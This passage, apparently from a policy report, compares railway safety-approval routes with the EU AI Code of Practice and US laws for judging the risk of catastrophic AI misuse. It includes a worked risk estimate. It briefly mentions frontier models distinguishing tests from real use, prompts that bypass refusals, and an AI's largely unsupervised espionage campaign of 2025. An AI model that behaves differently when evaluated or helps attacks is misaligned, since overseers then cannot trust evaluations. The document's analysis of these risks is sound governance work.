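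Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, carried out one of the first detailed attempts. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and used the same basic sum for each:

*expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

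The baseline estimates assume a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, and they come from incident reports, case studies and an expert's review. Even these figures are uncertain, because attackers publish very little, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and neither has much reason to report failed attacks.

To estimate the chance of success, the model uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. An attacker must succeed at every tactic in the scenario, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the step before. Small errors in these estimates compound when multiplied. A ten-step attack succeeds 35% of the time if each step succeeds 90% of the time, but only 11% of the time if the true figure for each step is 80%.

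To connect this to AI, Murray and colleagues took tasks from the benchmarks Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software vulnerabilities) and ranked them by difficulty. Experts estimated what each input would be if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given level of difficulty. A developer could then, in principle, use a new model's benchmark score to look up the risk. But as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, no data connect the ability to solve a hacking puzzle with the number of criminals who will launch attacks, so that connection is based entirely on judgement.

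Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for every input, then discussed the answers in a workshop and gave a second set. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets experts revise their views after hearing one another's reasons. A single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, required 50 such estimates from each expert in each round. The process was too slow and expensive to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) produced those estimates while playing five invented experts, and one human expert looked through them for implausible values.

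With the best AI models of October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. The estimates rose again for a hypothetical AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. In the other two scenarios, espionage by top-level state teams and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimates for the October 2025 models were below the baseline. This was partly an artefact of the method, because the language model sometimes gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average even where the model predicted little change.

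Human experts and experts simulated by a language model both made estimates for the ransomware scenario involving small companies. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figures for the increase in total risk were much larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. A developer could therefore get a much lower risk estimate by using simulated experts instead of human ones.

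Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative so that developers can see when they are approaching one. They recommend Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also use. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables. The probability of each variable depends on the ones that feed into it, so evidence about one changes the estimates for others. In a made-up example, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model can run a phishing campaign unaided. Models with this ability pass the company's test 90% of the time, and models without it pass 10% of the time. If the new model passes, the probability that it has the ability rises to 69%, and every estimate that depends on that ability rises too.

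Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold. Phishing suits the approach well because attacks are frequent and defenders can check the network's output against what happens, then correct the network. In a network for biological catastrophe, new test results would update the estimates of what a model can do, but there would be very little evidence about how many people will attempt an attack and what the consequences will be.

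### How far to trust the experts

The nine experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, none of which anyone can measure, than about probabilities. Their estimates of these quantities spread further apart as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues note that the quantities may have varied more partly because a probability can't exceed one, while the number of attackers has no such limit. They also examined whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as someone aware of being an outlier perhaps should. Some did so consistently and others hardly at all. One expert's value for an AI-assisted attack was three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

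Checks like these can detect inconsistency, but they can't show whether the experts are right. The laboratory trial gave a rare chance to compare forecasts with actual results. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the trial's results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without language models and 27% would complete it with them. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with models would have finished, but only four did.

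The forecasters had a fairly easy question by the standards of risk modelling. The tasks were exactly defined, the participants were ordinary volunteers, and the results would be known within months. A risk model for biological catastrophe requires an estimate of how many people will attempt mass murder, perhaps using an AI model that does not exist yet. No trial can test whether that estimate is wrong by a factor of five or a hundred.

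One result is not enough to conclude that experts exaggerate and that developers can lower the experts' estimates. The forecasters overestimated the novices in both groups, so part of their error was about how hard laboratory work is, not about AI. And if wrong advice from the models held the novices back, the same forecasts might be too low for later models.

### A worked estimate and the railway rule

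An invented example shows what uncertainty of this size does to a decision. A developer wants to know how many additional biological catastrophes a year its model would cause. It asks experts for three inputs, and they give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true value:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who might try | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that each tries in a given year | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
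| Rise in the chance of success because of the model (percentage points) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 5 |

These ranges are not especially wide for such questions. The experts think in multiples ("it could be ten times more or ten times fewer"), so the developer treats each input as lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and assumes that the inputs are independent. Multiplying the inputs' medians gives a median of about 0.007 catastrophes a year, or one every 140 years.

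To combine the ranges, the developer converts each to a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale by dividing the natural logarithm of high/low by 3.29. The results are 1.40, 1.40 and 1.19. The standard deviation for the product is the square root of the sum of their squares, 2.31, so its 90% range extends from the median by a factor of e^(1.645 × 2.31), or about 45, in each direction. If the developer trusts the experts, it can be 90% sure that the rate lies between about 0.00016 and 0.3 a year, which is between one catastrophe in more than 6,000 years and one in about three years.

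If the target is 0.01 a year, the median meets it, but the mean is about 0.1, ten times the target, because the high values pull the average up. The mean is what matters for expected deaths. There is a 44% chance that the true rate exceeds the target. Whether the estimate permits a release therefore depends on which summary the developer reports.

Changes to the inputs have the same effect. If 10,000 people might try instead of 1,000, the median rises to 0.07, seven times the target. If each person is ten times less likely to try, the median falls to 0.0007, well below the target. Both alternatives are within the ranges the experts gave.

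Under the accuracy condition in the European Commission's 2013 railway Regulation, minor changes in the assumptions behind a risk estimate must not lead to significantly different requirements. The estimation method must also correctly reflect the system in all its operational modes, which is difficult for an AI model because nobody can list all its uses.

The estimate fails the Commission's test. A tenfold change would not be minor in railway engineering, but here the experts' ranges span a factor of 50 or 100, so a competent person could make a tenfold change in good faith. A much smaller change also moves the median from below the target to above it, such as assuming that the model raises the chance of success by 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.7. A trial would need nearly 9,000 people in each group to reliably distinguish a success rate of 0.7% from one of 1.1%, and the largest laboratory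 trial so far had 77.

Better measurement of uplift would not make the estimate precise. Even if an enormous trial established that the rise in success was exactly 0.7 percentage points, the 90% range would narrow only to between 0.00027 and 0.18, because most of the uncertainty comes from how many people might try and how likely each is to do so.

The developer could add a safety buffer by applying the target to the top of the range. Its safeguards would then have to cut the risk by a factor of about 32, from 0.3 to 0.01. This protects the public better, but it makes the requirement depend on how unsure the experts say they are. If they widened their range for the number of people from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1,000, around the same middle value, the safeguards would have to cut the risk by a factor of 70.

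Such an estimate can still settle some questions, such as whether a model needs safeguards. The middle share in the previous section's allocation was 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for each hazard in each model. Even the bottom of the range in this example is about 300 times higher, so no reasonable change to one input would make the model acceptable without safeguards. But the developer would not know how effective the safeguards must be. At the median, they must cut the risk by a factor of 14,000, and a tenfold change in any input would change that factor to 1,400 or 140,000.

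This range assumes that the inputs are independent, but high values are likely to occur together, because a model that gives much more effective help will probably also attract more people who want to use it. That would widen the range further.

### What the estimates are still good for

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions, such as whether to release an AI model, on their exact figures. They suggest using their risk models to compare and rank risks, so that defenders know where to focus first. They also argue that published numbers help experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "high" may discover only by comparing numbers that one expects a hundred attackers and the other ten thousand.

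The worked example supports part of this reply. Suppose that one safeguard would stop half of all attempts and another would stop nine in ten. The second leaves a fifth as much risk as the first, whether 100 people might try or 10,000, because the number of attempts is the same for both. A developer can therefore compare the safeguards without knowing how many people might try, which is the input that ruined the overall estimate. It does need to know the share of attempts that each safeguard stops. It can test for that, as long as it accounts for attackers adapting to whichever safeguard it chooses.

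The published cyber models do not yet make this comparison. Murray and colleagues assumed that every attacker has full access to an AI model's abilities, on the grounds that determined people can currently get around most safeguards. A developer would have to add a term for the chance that the safeguards fail. The models also leave out how defenders will respond to AI-assisted attacks. They do not separately model the rare attacks that cause extreme damage, which are the only ones that an estimate of catastrophic misuse concerns.

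Rankings of the steps within an attack are less reliable. In the cyber models, AI appears to help attackers most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and doing the final damage. A company could use this ranking to decide which defences to strengthen. But the ranking varied considerably between scenarios, and in eight of the nine scenarios it came from the simulated experts.

Ranking one danger against another is harder still. If a developer is deciding whether biological or cyber misuse should get more of its safety budget, the number of people who might try no longer cancels out, since different people would attempt each, and neither does the damage. The developer has to compare two totals, either of which could be wrong by a factor of 45, so their order could easily reverse. Moving staff from biological to cyber safeguards because of those totals relies on the same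 guesses as comparing a total with a target.

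## Codes of practice and the law

In railway law, a company does not have to estimate a risk if a suitable code of practice covers it. The company enters the code in its hazard record, and following the code becomes the safety requirement. An AI developer that cannot defend an estimate of the risk of catastrophic misuse would probably prefer this to the other two routes, if a suitable code existed.

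### What makes a code suitable

The European Commission's 2013 Regulation sets three conditions for using a code of practice. The code must be widely recognised in the railway industry, or else the company must justify using it and the independent assessor must accept it. The code must be relevant to controlling the hazard in question in that system. And assessors must be able to obtain it on request, so that they can check how the company applied it.

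Even when codes cover every hazard, the company must still look for hazards, at least closely enough to confirm that each code is relevant and to find any departures from it. It must document this work, and an independent assessor must examine the result. If following a code doesn't make the risk of a hazard acceptable, the company must find further measures through a reference system or an explicit estimate.

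A company may also depart from a code, but it must then show that its alternative is at least as safe. For example, a company that wanted to protect a footbridge with a new kind of barrier would have to show that the barrier protects the bridge at least as well as supports built to the Eurocode values. It would need to know how well those supports work, but not how often trains derail, since that is the same for both designs.

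A code gets its authority from past experience of controlling the hazard. Under the Regulation, a code is relevant if it has been used successfully in similar cases. A designer of pressure vessels can look up the required wall thickness without calculating how often vessels burst, because engineers have built many vessels to similar rules and corrected the rules when vessels failed.

A code of practice can draw on experience with parts of a disaster, even if the whole disaster has rarely happened. Few trains have struck footbridges, but engineers know a good deal about how trains derail and what forces concrete can resist, and they can combine the two. A code for AI misuse might draw on how often a filter blocks known kinds of dangerous request. But attackers adapt to filters, so past performance is weaker evidence of future performance for a filter than for a bridge support.

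### The steps of the EU Code

The nearest thing to a code of practice for frontier AI is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), published in July 2025. It elaborates on duties that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes on companies whose general-purpose models present "systemic risk". This term roughly means risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and could affect the public on a large scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision, lists four duties: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

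Those duties take up less than a page. The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, turns them into ten commitments. A company that signs must write a safety framework and then, for each model, go through the following steps before release:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, and write scenarios for how each risk might lead to harm.
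2. It analyses each risk. It gathers outside information, tests the model, maps the pathways to harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity.
3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. To do so it compares the model with tiers that it has defined in its framework, and adds a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that attackers may defeat.
4. If the risk isn't acceptable, it adds safeguards or restricts the release, and repeats the assessment. It may proceed only once it has found the risks acceptable.
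5. It reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

After release, the company monitors the model and reports serious incidents. It must update its report if something undermines the original justification, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable.

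The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the company can deliver most of it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The chapter does not require the company to wait for approval. The company decides whether to release the model, as the proposer does under the railway Regulation, although the proposer must first have an independent assessor's report. The EU Code also generally requires outside evaluators to test the model, with exceptions, including one for a company that searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

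### What the EU Code fixes and what it leaves open

The chapter is much more specific on some subjects than on others:

| Subject | What the EU Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Four named risks, and a process for finding others | Which other risks are systemic, and which scenarios to study |
| Estimation | The developer must estimate probability and severity | The method and format, which may be qualitative |
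| Acceptance | For the four named risks, measurable tiers defined by capabilities, including one the model has not reached | Where each tier begins, and how the tiers determine what is acceptable |
| Safeguards against misuse | They must be "appropriate" and robust enough under attack | Which safeguards to use, and how robust is enough |
| Security | 25 objectives, each with a listed measure | Alternatives that achieve the same objective |
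| Incidents | Deadlines for the first report, from two to 15 days | What corrective action to take |

The security provisions most resemble an engineering code. For example, a company must encrypt a model's weights with at least 256-bit security to prevent theft while they are stored or moved. It may use a different measure if that achieves the same objective, much as a railway company may depart from a code if the result is as safe. The company chooses which attackers it will defend against, but it must include insiders and outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Even in these provisions, several listed measures apply only "as appropriate".

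The rules on reporting incidents are equally concrete. A company must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

For safeguards against misuse, by contrast, the chapter lists eight kinds as examples, including filters, training a model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. None is compulsory, and a company can choose its own combination as long as the safeguards are appropriate and the company finds the remaining risk acceptable.

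That judgement depends on the tiers, which the company also sets. Suppose two developers have identical models that give novices useful help with a few steps of making a pathogen. One has set its unacceptable tier at help with any important step, and the other at help that lets a novice complete the whole process. Both tiers are measurable and concern capabilities. The first developer must add safeguards before release, but the second may be able to release its model as it is. The second would have to justify its tier to the AI Office, but the EU Code has no tier of its own to compare it with.

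CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It considers the main protection to be that they set this limit beforehand and cannot loosen it once a model is finished. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes a similar case and adds that companies must now estimate risks, whereas previously they typically only compared test results with capability thresholds.

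Both benefits are limited. A company needs to have its framework in place only two weeks before it puts a model on the market. It may change the framework later, as long as it records how and why and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. This rule makes a change of convenience visible to the AI Office but doesn't prevent it. The required risk estimate can be as simple as "moderate", from which the AI Office is unlikely to learn much more than it did from the test results.

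### Is it a code of practice in the engineering sense?

The European Commission (2025) describes the chapter as a set of "concrete state-of-the-art practices for managing systemic risks". An engineer would ask whether following those practices controls the hazard.

The EU Code does well on the railway conditions of recognition, since most leading Western developers have signed it, and openness, since anyone can read it. It fails on relevance because no developer can point to similar cases in which these practices kept the risk of catastrophic misuse acceptably low. The practices are too new, and a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence anyway.

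The EU Code defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as best at a given time, and "state of the art" as work at the forefront that goes beyond best practice. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art methods to test models and estimate risks. This requirement is sensible in a young field, where the accepted methods may be poor. But railway engineers trust a code because people have long used it, and a method at the forefront has, almost by definition, little history of use.

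The larger difference is that railway law lets a company stop analysing the risk once it has followed the rules, whereas a company that signs up to the EU Code has agreed to do that analysis. It must estimate probability and severity, choose a criterion and argue that the result is acceptable, which is the third route, explicit risk estimation. The EU Code standardises how a developer does this, but all the difficulties of estimating misuse remain.

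METR (2025) has published a template for company safety frameworks, based mainly on this chapter. METR cautions that the template does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. An engineer would want a firmer endorsement before relying on a code to close a hazard.

One possible defence of the EU Code is that engineers also use codes that govern process. DO-178C, the main aviation standard for software, consists largely of objectives for how a team specifies, reviews and tests a program. It contains no figure for how often the program may fail, and regulators accept it. A code therefore isn't inferior merely because it governs process. But the aviation industry has used DO-178C and its predecessors for decades. Its users also start from requirements that other engineers have already derived from an analysis of the aircraft's hazards. Under the EU Code, the same developer follows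 the process and decides what the process must achieve.

The EU Code is largely a code for process when it comes to catastrophic misuse by ordinary users, but less so for theft of model weights. Many of the security measures it lists, such as multi-factor authentication and encryption, have long track records in other industries. Those records give some confidence that the measures will stop ordinary criminals, but less that they will stop a state's intelligence service. A company may leave intelligence services out of its security goal if it doesn't expect them to attack.

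One provision works like a small engineering code. Companies must assign clear responsibility for managing risk, and the chapter describes an arrangement of board committees, executives and internal auditors that is "presumed" to satisfy this duty, so a company that adopts it need not argue further that its responsibilities are clear. The drafters could write this rule because large companies have long experience with boards and auditors. They wrote no similar rule for safeguards against biological misuse because they had no comparable experience to draw on.

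### What signing gives a company

A company that signs the EU Code still has to comply with the AI Act. Under Article 55, it may rely on a code of practice to "demonstrate compliance" with its duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request). A company that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

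Signing the EU Code gives a company a known method of showing compliance, so it doesn't have to invent one. But the Code's stated objectives note that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission could accept that a company had carried out every step and still find that it had not adequately mitigated a risk.

A harmonised standard would give stronger protection than the EU Code. A company that follows one has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it complies with the duties the standard covers, though they can still try to show otherwise. A signatory to the Code has no such presumption and must show that it complies. Neither instrument goes as far as a railway code of practice, under which the risk itself counts as acceptable.

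No harmonised standard covers these duties yet, so the EU Code may have to serve in place of one for some time. The AI Act's recent amendments, as adopted by the Council of the European Union (2026), add an instruction to request standards without undue delay, but it applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices or recruitment, and not to frontier models as such.

The same amendments rewrote the paragraph of Article 56 on how the authorities evaluate codes. They entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Commission must now assess whether codes cover the duties in the Act, taking the utmost account of the opinion of a board of member states' representatives, and publish its view of their adequacy. The new paragraph no longer allows the Commission to approve a code formally and give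 it general validity throughout the EU. Article 55 still refers to companies that do not adhere to an "approved" code, so the meaning of approval is less clear than before. In practice, a favourable published assessment will probably serve as approval.

More than 20 companies had signed the EU Code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta has the same duties under the Act as other providers, but it has to show by other means that it meets them.

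The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. It does not appear to have announced a fine or a recall under these powers yet. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

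These powers matter more than they would if the EU Code were an engineering code that specified the safeguards. An inspector could then simply check whether the company had installed them. Because the EU Code lets the company choose its own criterion, the AI Office has to judge whether that criterion is good enough and be prepared to defend its judgement against the company's experts.

### What American measures require

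American measures also mostly avoid prescribing safeguards. Their rules cover content (what must be true of a model or its safeguards), process (what the company must do to assess and manage risk), and disclosure.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, mainly imposes process and disclosure requirements. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework that covers several topics, including how they set capability thresholds, test whether models reach them, choose safeguards and protect model weights. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't specify where a threshold should lie or which safeguards a developer should apply when a model reaches it, but a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

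Penalties for breaking a safety framework give developers a reason to write vague ones. A developer that commits to a particular test and a particular response can be penalized for not following through, while one that commits only to "appropriate" measures faces little risk. Publishing the frameworks discourages vagueness, because customers, journalists and competitors can see which ones are vague. Whether that pressure outweighs the legal incentive is an open question.

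The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court would have had to decide what risk is unreasonable, possibly after the harm had happened. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's SB 53. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

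New York, California and the EU set different deadlines for reporting incidents. New York allows a developer 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company that signs the EU Code has between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. A single incident could therefore require three reports due on different dates, although a company can meet all the deadlines by working to the shortest.

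An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Of the American proposals, this came closest to the legal effect of an engineering code, because following a certifier's rules would have protected the developer. But the certifiers would have had no more experience of preventing catastrophic misuse than anyone else. They would also have depended on developers for business, and developers would presumably have preferred less demanding certifiers.

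President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and set up a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, but the accord doesn't set a level of risk to check them against.

These measures require developers to explain how they will keep risk acceptable, and in some cases to follow through. Unlike a railway code for engineers, they don't specify what to build to achieve this.

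### Specific rules or general principles

Lawmakers may have had good reasons not to prescribe safeguards. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing a requirement. A principle states an aim, such as making AI systems safe and secure, while a rule states a particular action, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol. Most requirements fall between the two.

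Rules make it clear what companies must do, and they cost less to enforce. An official can check in an afternoon whether a company reported an incident within five days. It might take a team of specialists months to determine whether the company's safety margin was "appropriate", and the company could argue that it had interpreted the word differently. Companies under commercial pressure will tend to choose the interpretation that lets them release their systems.

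The case against rules is strongest where methods are immature, because a rule can require every developer to use a method that later proves poor and discourage them from replacing it. Suppose that in late 2025 a regulator had required developers to test for biological uplift with an eight-week laboratory trial of novices and treated a null result as sufficient evidence of safety. Developers could still cite a trial of mid-2025 models that found no significant effect, although newer models give more accurate advice. Changing the rule might take longer than developing the next model.

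Rules can also encourage box-ticking. A company that has to run ten named tests may run them well and ignore a danger they don't cover, even one that its own staff consider more serious. If something goes wrong, the company can say it did everything required.

Defenders of rules reply that regulators can revise them on a schedule. The drafters of the EU Code asked for this in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, suggesting, for example, a review every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is a long time given how much AI-assisted cyberattacks changed within 2025 alone, so emergency updates might be needed more often than the drafters hoped.

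A law can discourage box-ticking by making its rules a minimum rather than the whole duty. Under the railway Regulation, a company must find further measures if following a code of practice doesn't make a risk acceptable. An AI law could likewise require named tests and still hold the company responsible for dangers the tests miss. The company could then no longer use passing the tests as an excuse, but it would also lose some of the certainty that made rules attractive, because it could pass every test and still not have done enough.

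Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin with principles, supervise closely how developers apply them, quickly build regulators' expertise, and probably move towards rules over time. They base this on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The EU Code moved in a similar direction during drafting. Its third draft, of March 2025, replaced some prescriptive rules with expected results and dropped its key performance indicators, according to LexisNexis (2025).

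Supervision is the weak point of this recommendation. Principles with little oversight amount to self-regulation, and close oversight requires people who understand frontier models as well as the developers do. The EU Code's drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. The 2026 amendments provide for "adequate resources" for the office but give no figure. A regulator with too few experts to enforce good principles might do better with crude rules that it can enforce.

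Some requirements can be specific rules while others are principles. A specific rule has few drawbacks and is easy to check where people already have experience of what works, as with encryption, access control and incident reporting. For safeguards against biological misuse, a rule naming a particular filter would give false confidence, and a principle that developers must support with strong evidence seems better for now. The EU Code roughly follows this pattern, but it lets developers choose the criterion their evidence must meet.

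A true code of practice could eventually develop from these arrangements. The AI Office now receives reports on many developers' safeguards, and serious incident reports must include any relevant patterns of near misses (cases that could have led to a serious incident but didn't). If the office compared these reports, it might learn which safeguards attackers repeatedly defeat and which ones stop them, and turn the more effective ones into rules without waiting for a catastrophe. This would work sooner for cyberattacks, which are frequent, than for biological attacks, where even near misses are few and a developer may never learn of them.

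## Comparison with a reference system

A company with no suitable code of practice can still avoid estimating a risk if a similar system is already in use and people accept its risk. If a new AI model is no more dangerous than an existing one whose risk is acceptable, the new model's risk is acceptable too, even if nobody has quantified either risk.

Comparing a new model's risk with a reference system's is easier than estimating it directly, because some of the inputs that are hardest to estimate, such as the number of people who might attempt an attack, can be the same for both and cancel out. The developer then only has to compare how much each model helps an attacker. The number of attackers no longer cancels out if the new model attracts more of them, perhaps because it is cheaper or better known.

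*MARIA* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) proposes this kind of comparison for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. They often cannot tell how well either one performs, because the true outcomes emerge late or never, or cost too much to collect. The paper notes that this problem is especially common with long-standing systems that people consider safe by convention. If the convention is wrong, a new system can match the old one and still be unsafe.

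### The conditions for a reference system

The European Commission's 2013 railway Regulation sets four conditions for a reference system:

- Experience in use has shown that it is acceptably safe, and it would still qualify for approval today.
- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
- It operates under similar conditions.
- Its environment is similar.

If a reference system meets all four criteria, the risks from the hazards it covers count as acceptable for the new system. The company can take its safety requirements from the reference system's safety analyses or safety records. Where the new system differs, the company must show that the new system is still at least as safe or, failing that, find additional measures for the differences. For example, a company whose new train has the same brakes as an older one but different doors could base its braking requirements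 on the older train and analyse only the doors.

The older system must still qualify for approval, which stops companies from copying a design that regulators accepted under weaker rules or that later proved faulty.

French transport engineers use a related principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) cites a definition under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. "Globally" refers to the total risk, so a new metro line can be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in others. For AI, current estimates are too uncertain to show whether, for example, a reduction in cyber risk would outweigh an increase in biological risk.

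### A new model and its predecessor

A developer's previous model meets the four conditions for a reference system poorly, although the developer knows it well and the public already uses it.

Developers often replace a frontier model within months, before its record in use can prove it safe. By the rule of three used earlier for failure-free trials, six months without a catastrophe only support an upper bound of six catastrophes a year. Some harm may also be delayed, because a person who used the old model to start work on a pathogen might need years to finish.

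It is also unclear what "would still qualify for approval" means for a model that no authority had to approve. A developer could ask whether it would release the old model today, given what it has learned since. If researchers have found a prompt that reliably bypasses the model's refusals, the developer may decide it would not, and the model is then a poor reference even if nobody has used the prompt to cause harm.

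The functions are rarely similar either, because developers usually release a new model so that it can do more. A model that can explain a network attack and one that can carry it out may both be sold as assistants, but they present different hazards.

A model's operating conditions can change even when the model does not. A developer might connect it to a web browser, allow it to run code, or let it work for hours without supervision. A good safety record in supervised conversations is weak evidence that a model will be safe when it works largely alone, as the AI did in the espionage campaign of 2025.

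The environment is the hardest condition to meet because attackers adapt. A method that worked on the old model may work on the new one, and attackers also gain access to other AI models they can use alongside it. Defenders learn too, so a model of unchanged ability might become less dangerous over time, but a developer would need evidence of this before relying on it.

The comparison is much stronger for modest changes, such as a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model with the same tools and safeguards. For larger changes, a developer could follow the railway rule and analyse only the differences, but these are harder to isolate in a model than in a train. New doors do not affect a train's brakes, whereas training a model to write better code might also make it better at planning laboratory work.

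### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), or EU Code, also allows a developer to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model" for a particular systemic risk, such as cyberattacks.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the EU Code's publication in July 2025 or have passed the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The EU Code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for other models if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights, so a competitor's closed model is very hard to use as a reference. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

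The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, for example in their tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

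The developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

Unlike the railway conditions, these do not require experience in use. A model released in June 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the EU Code's assessment, as long as nobody has good reason to think it unsafe.

The benefits are also smaller. A railway company need not analyse the risk any further, but an AI developer still has to identify and estimate the risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and report to the AI Office. It may skip four other things:

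- testing of the model by independent outside evaluators before release
- free access for outside evaluators after release
- the updated report that it must otherwise send to the AI Office at least every six months for its most capable models, provided the model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk identified
- publication of a summary of its report on the model

In return, the developer must explain in that report how both models meet their conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, for example because a serious weakness is discovered, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts it skipped. The new model can apparently stay on the market in the meantime.

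Most of these exemptions reduce scrutiny by outsiders, who might otherwise discover that the two models are not similar. Equal benchmark scores can be misleading, particularly because frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. The exemptions are reasonable for a cut-down version of a thoroughly tested model, but the developer of a model with a new design should arguably commission outside tests even if it believes it qualifies for an exemption.

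### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Most new frontier models are more capable than their predecessors, so developers often can't claim that a new model is at least as safe. Instead, they assess its marginal risk, which is how much risk it adds to some baseline. Williams and colleagues consider this sensible in general, because people can often make a meaningful comparison even when they can't estimate the absolute probability of a catastrophe. But a comparison with a reference system allows no increase in risk, whereas an assessment of marginal risk allows some, so somebody has to decide how much.

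Koessler and colleagues argue for expressing the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people.

The result also depends heavily on the baseline. In a hypothetical case, a developer tests how many novices can complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of making a weapon. With the new model, 16% succeed. The developer requires stronger safeguards if a model raises the success rate by more than five percentage points.

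| Baseline | Success rate | Increase with the new model | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 4% | 12 points | Yes |
| Internet search | 6% | 10 points | Yes |
| Best open-weight model | 9% | 7 points | Yes |
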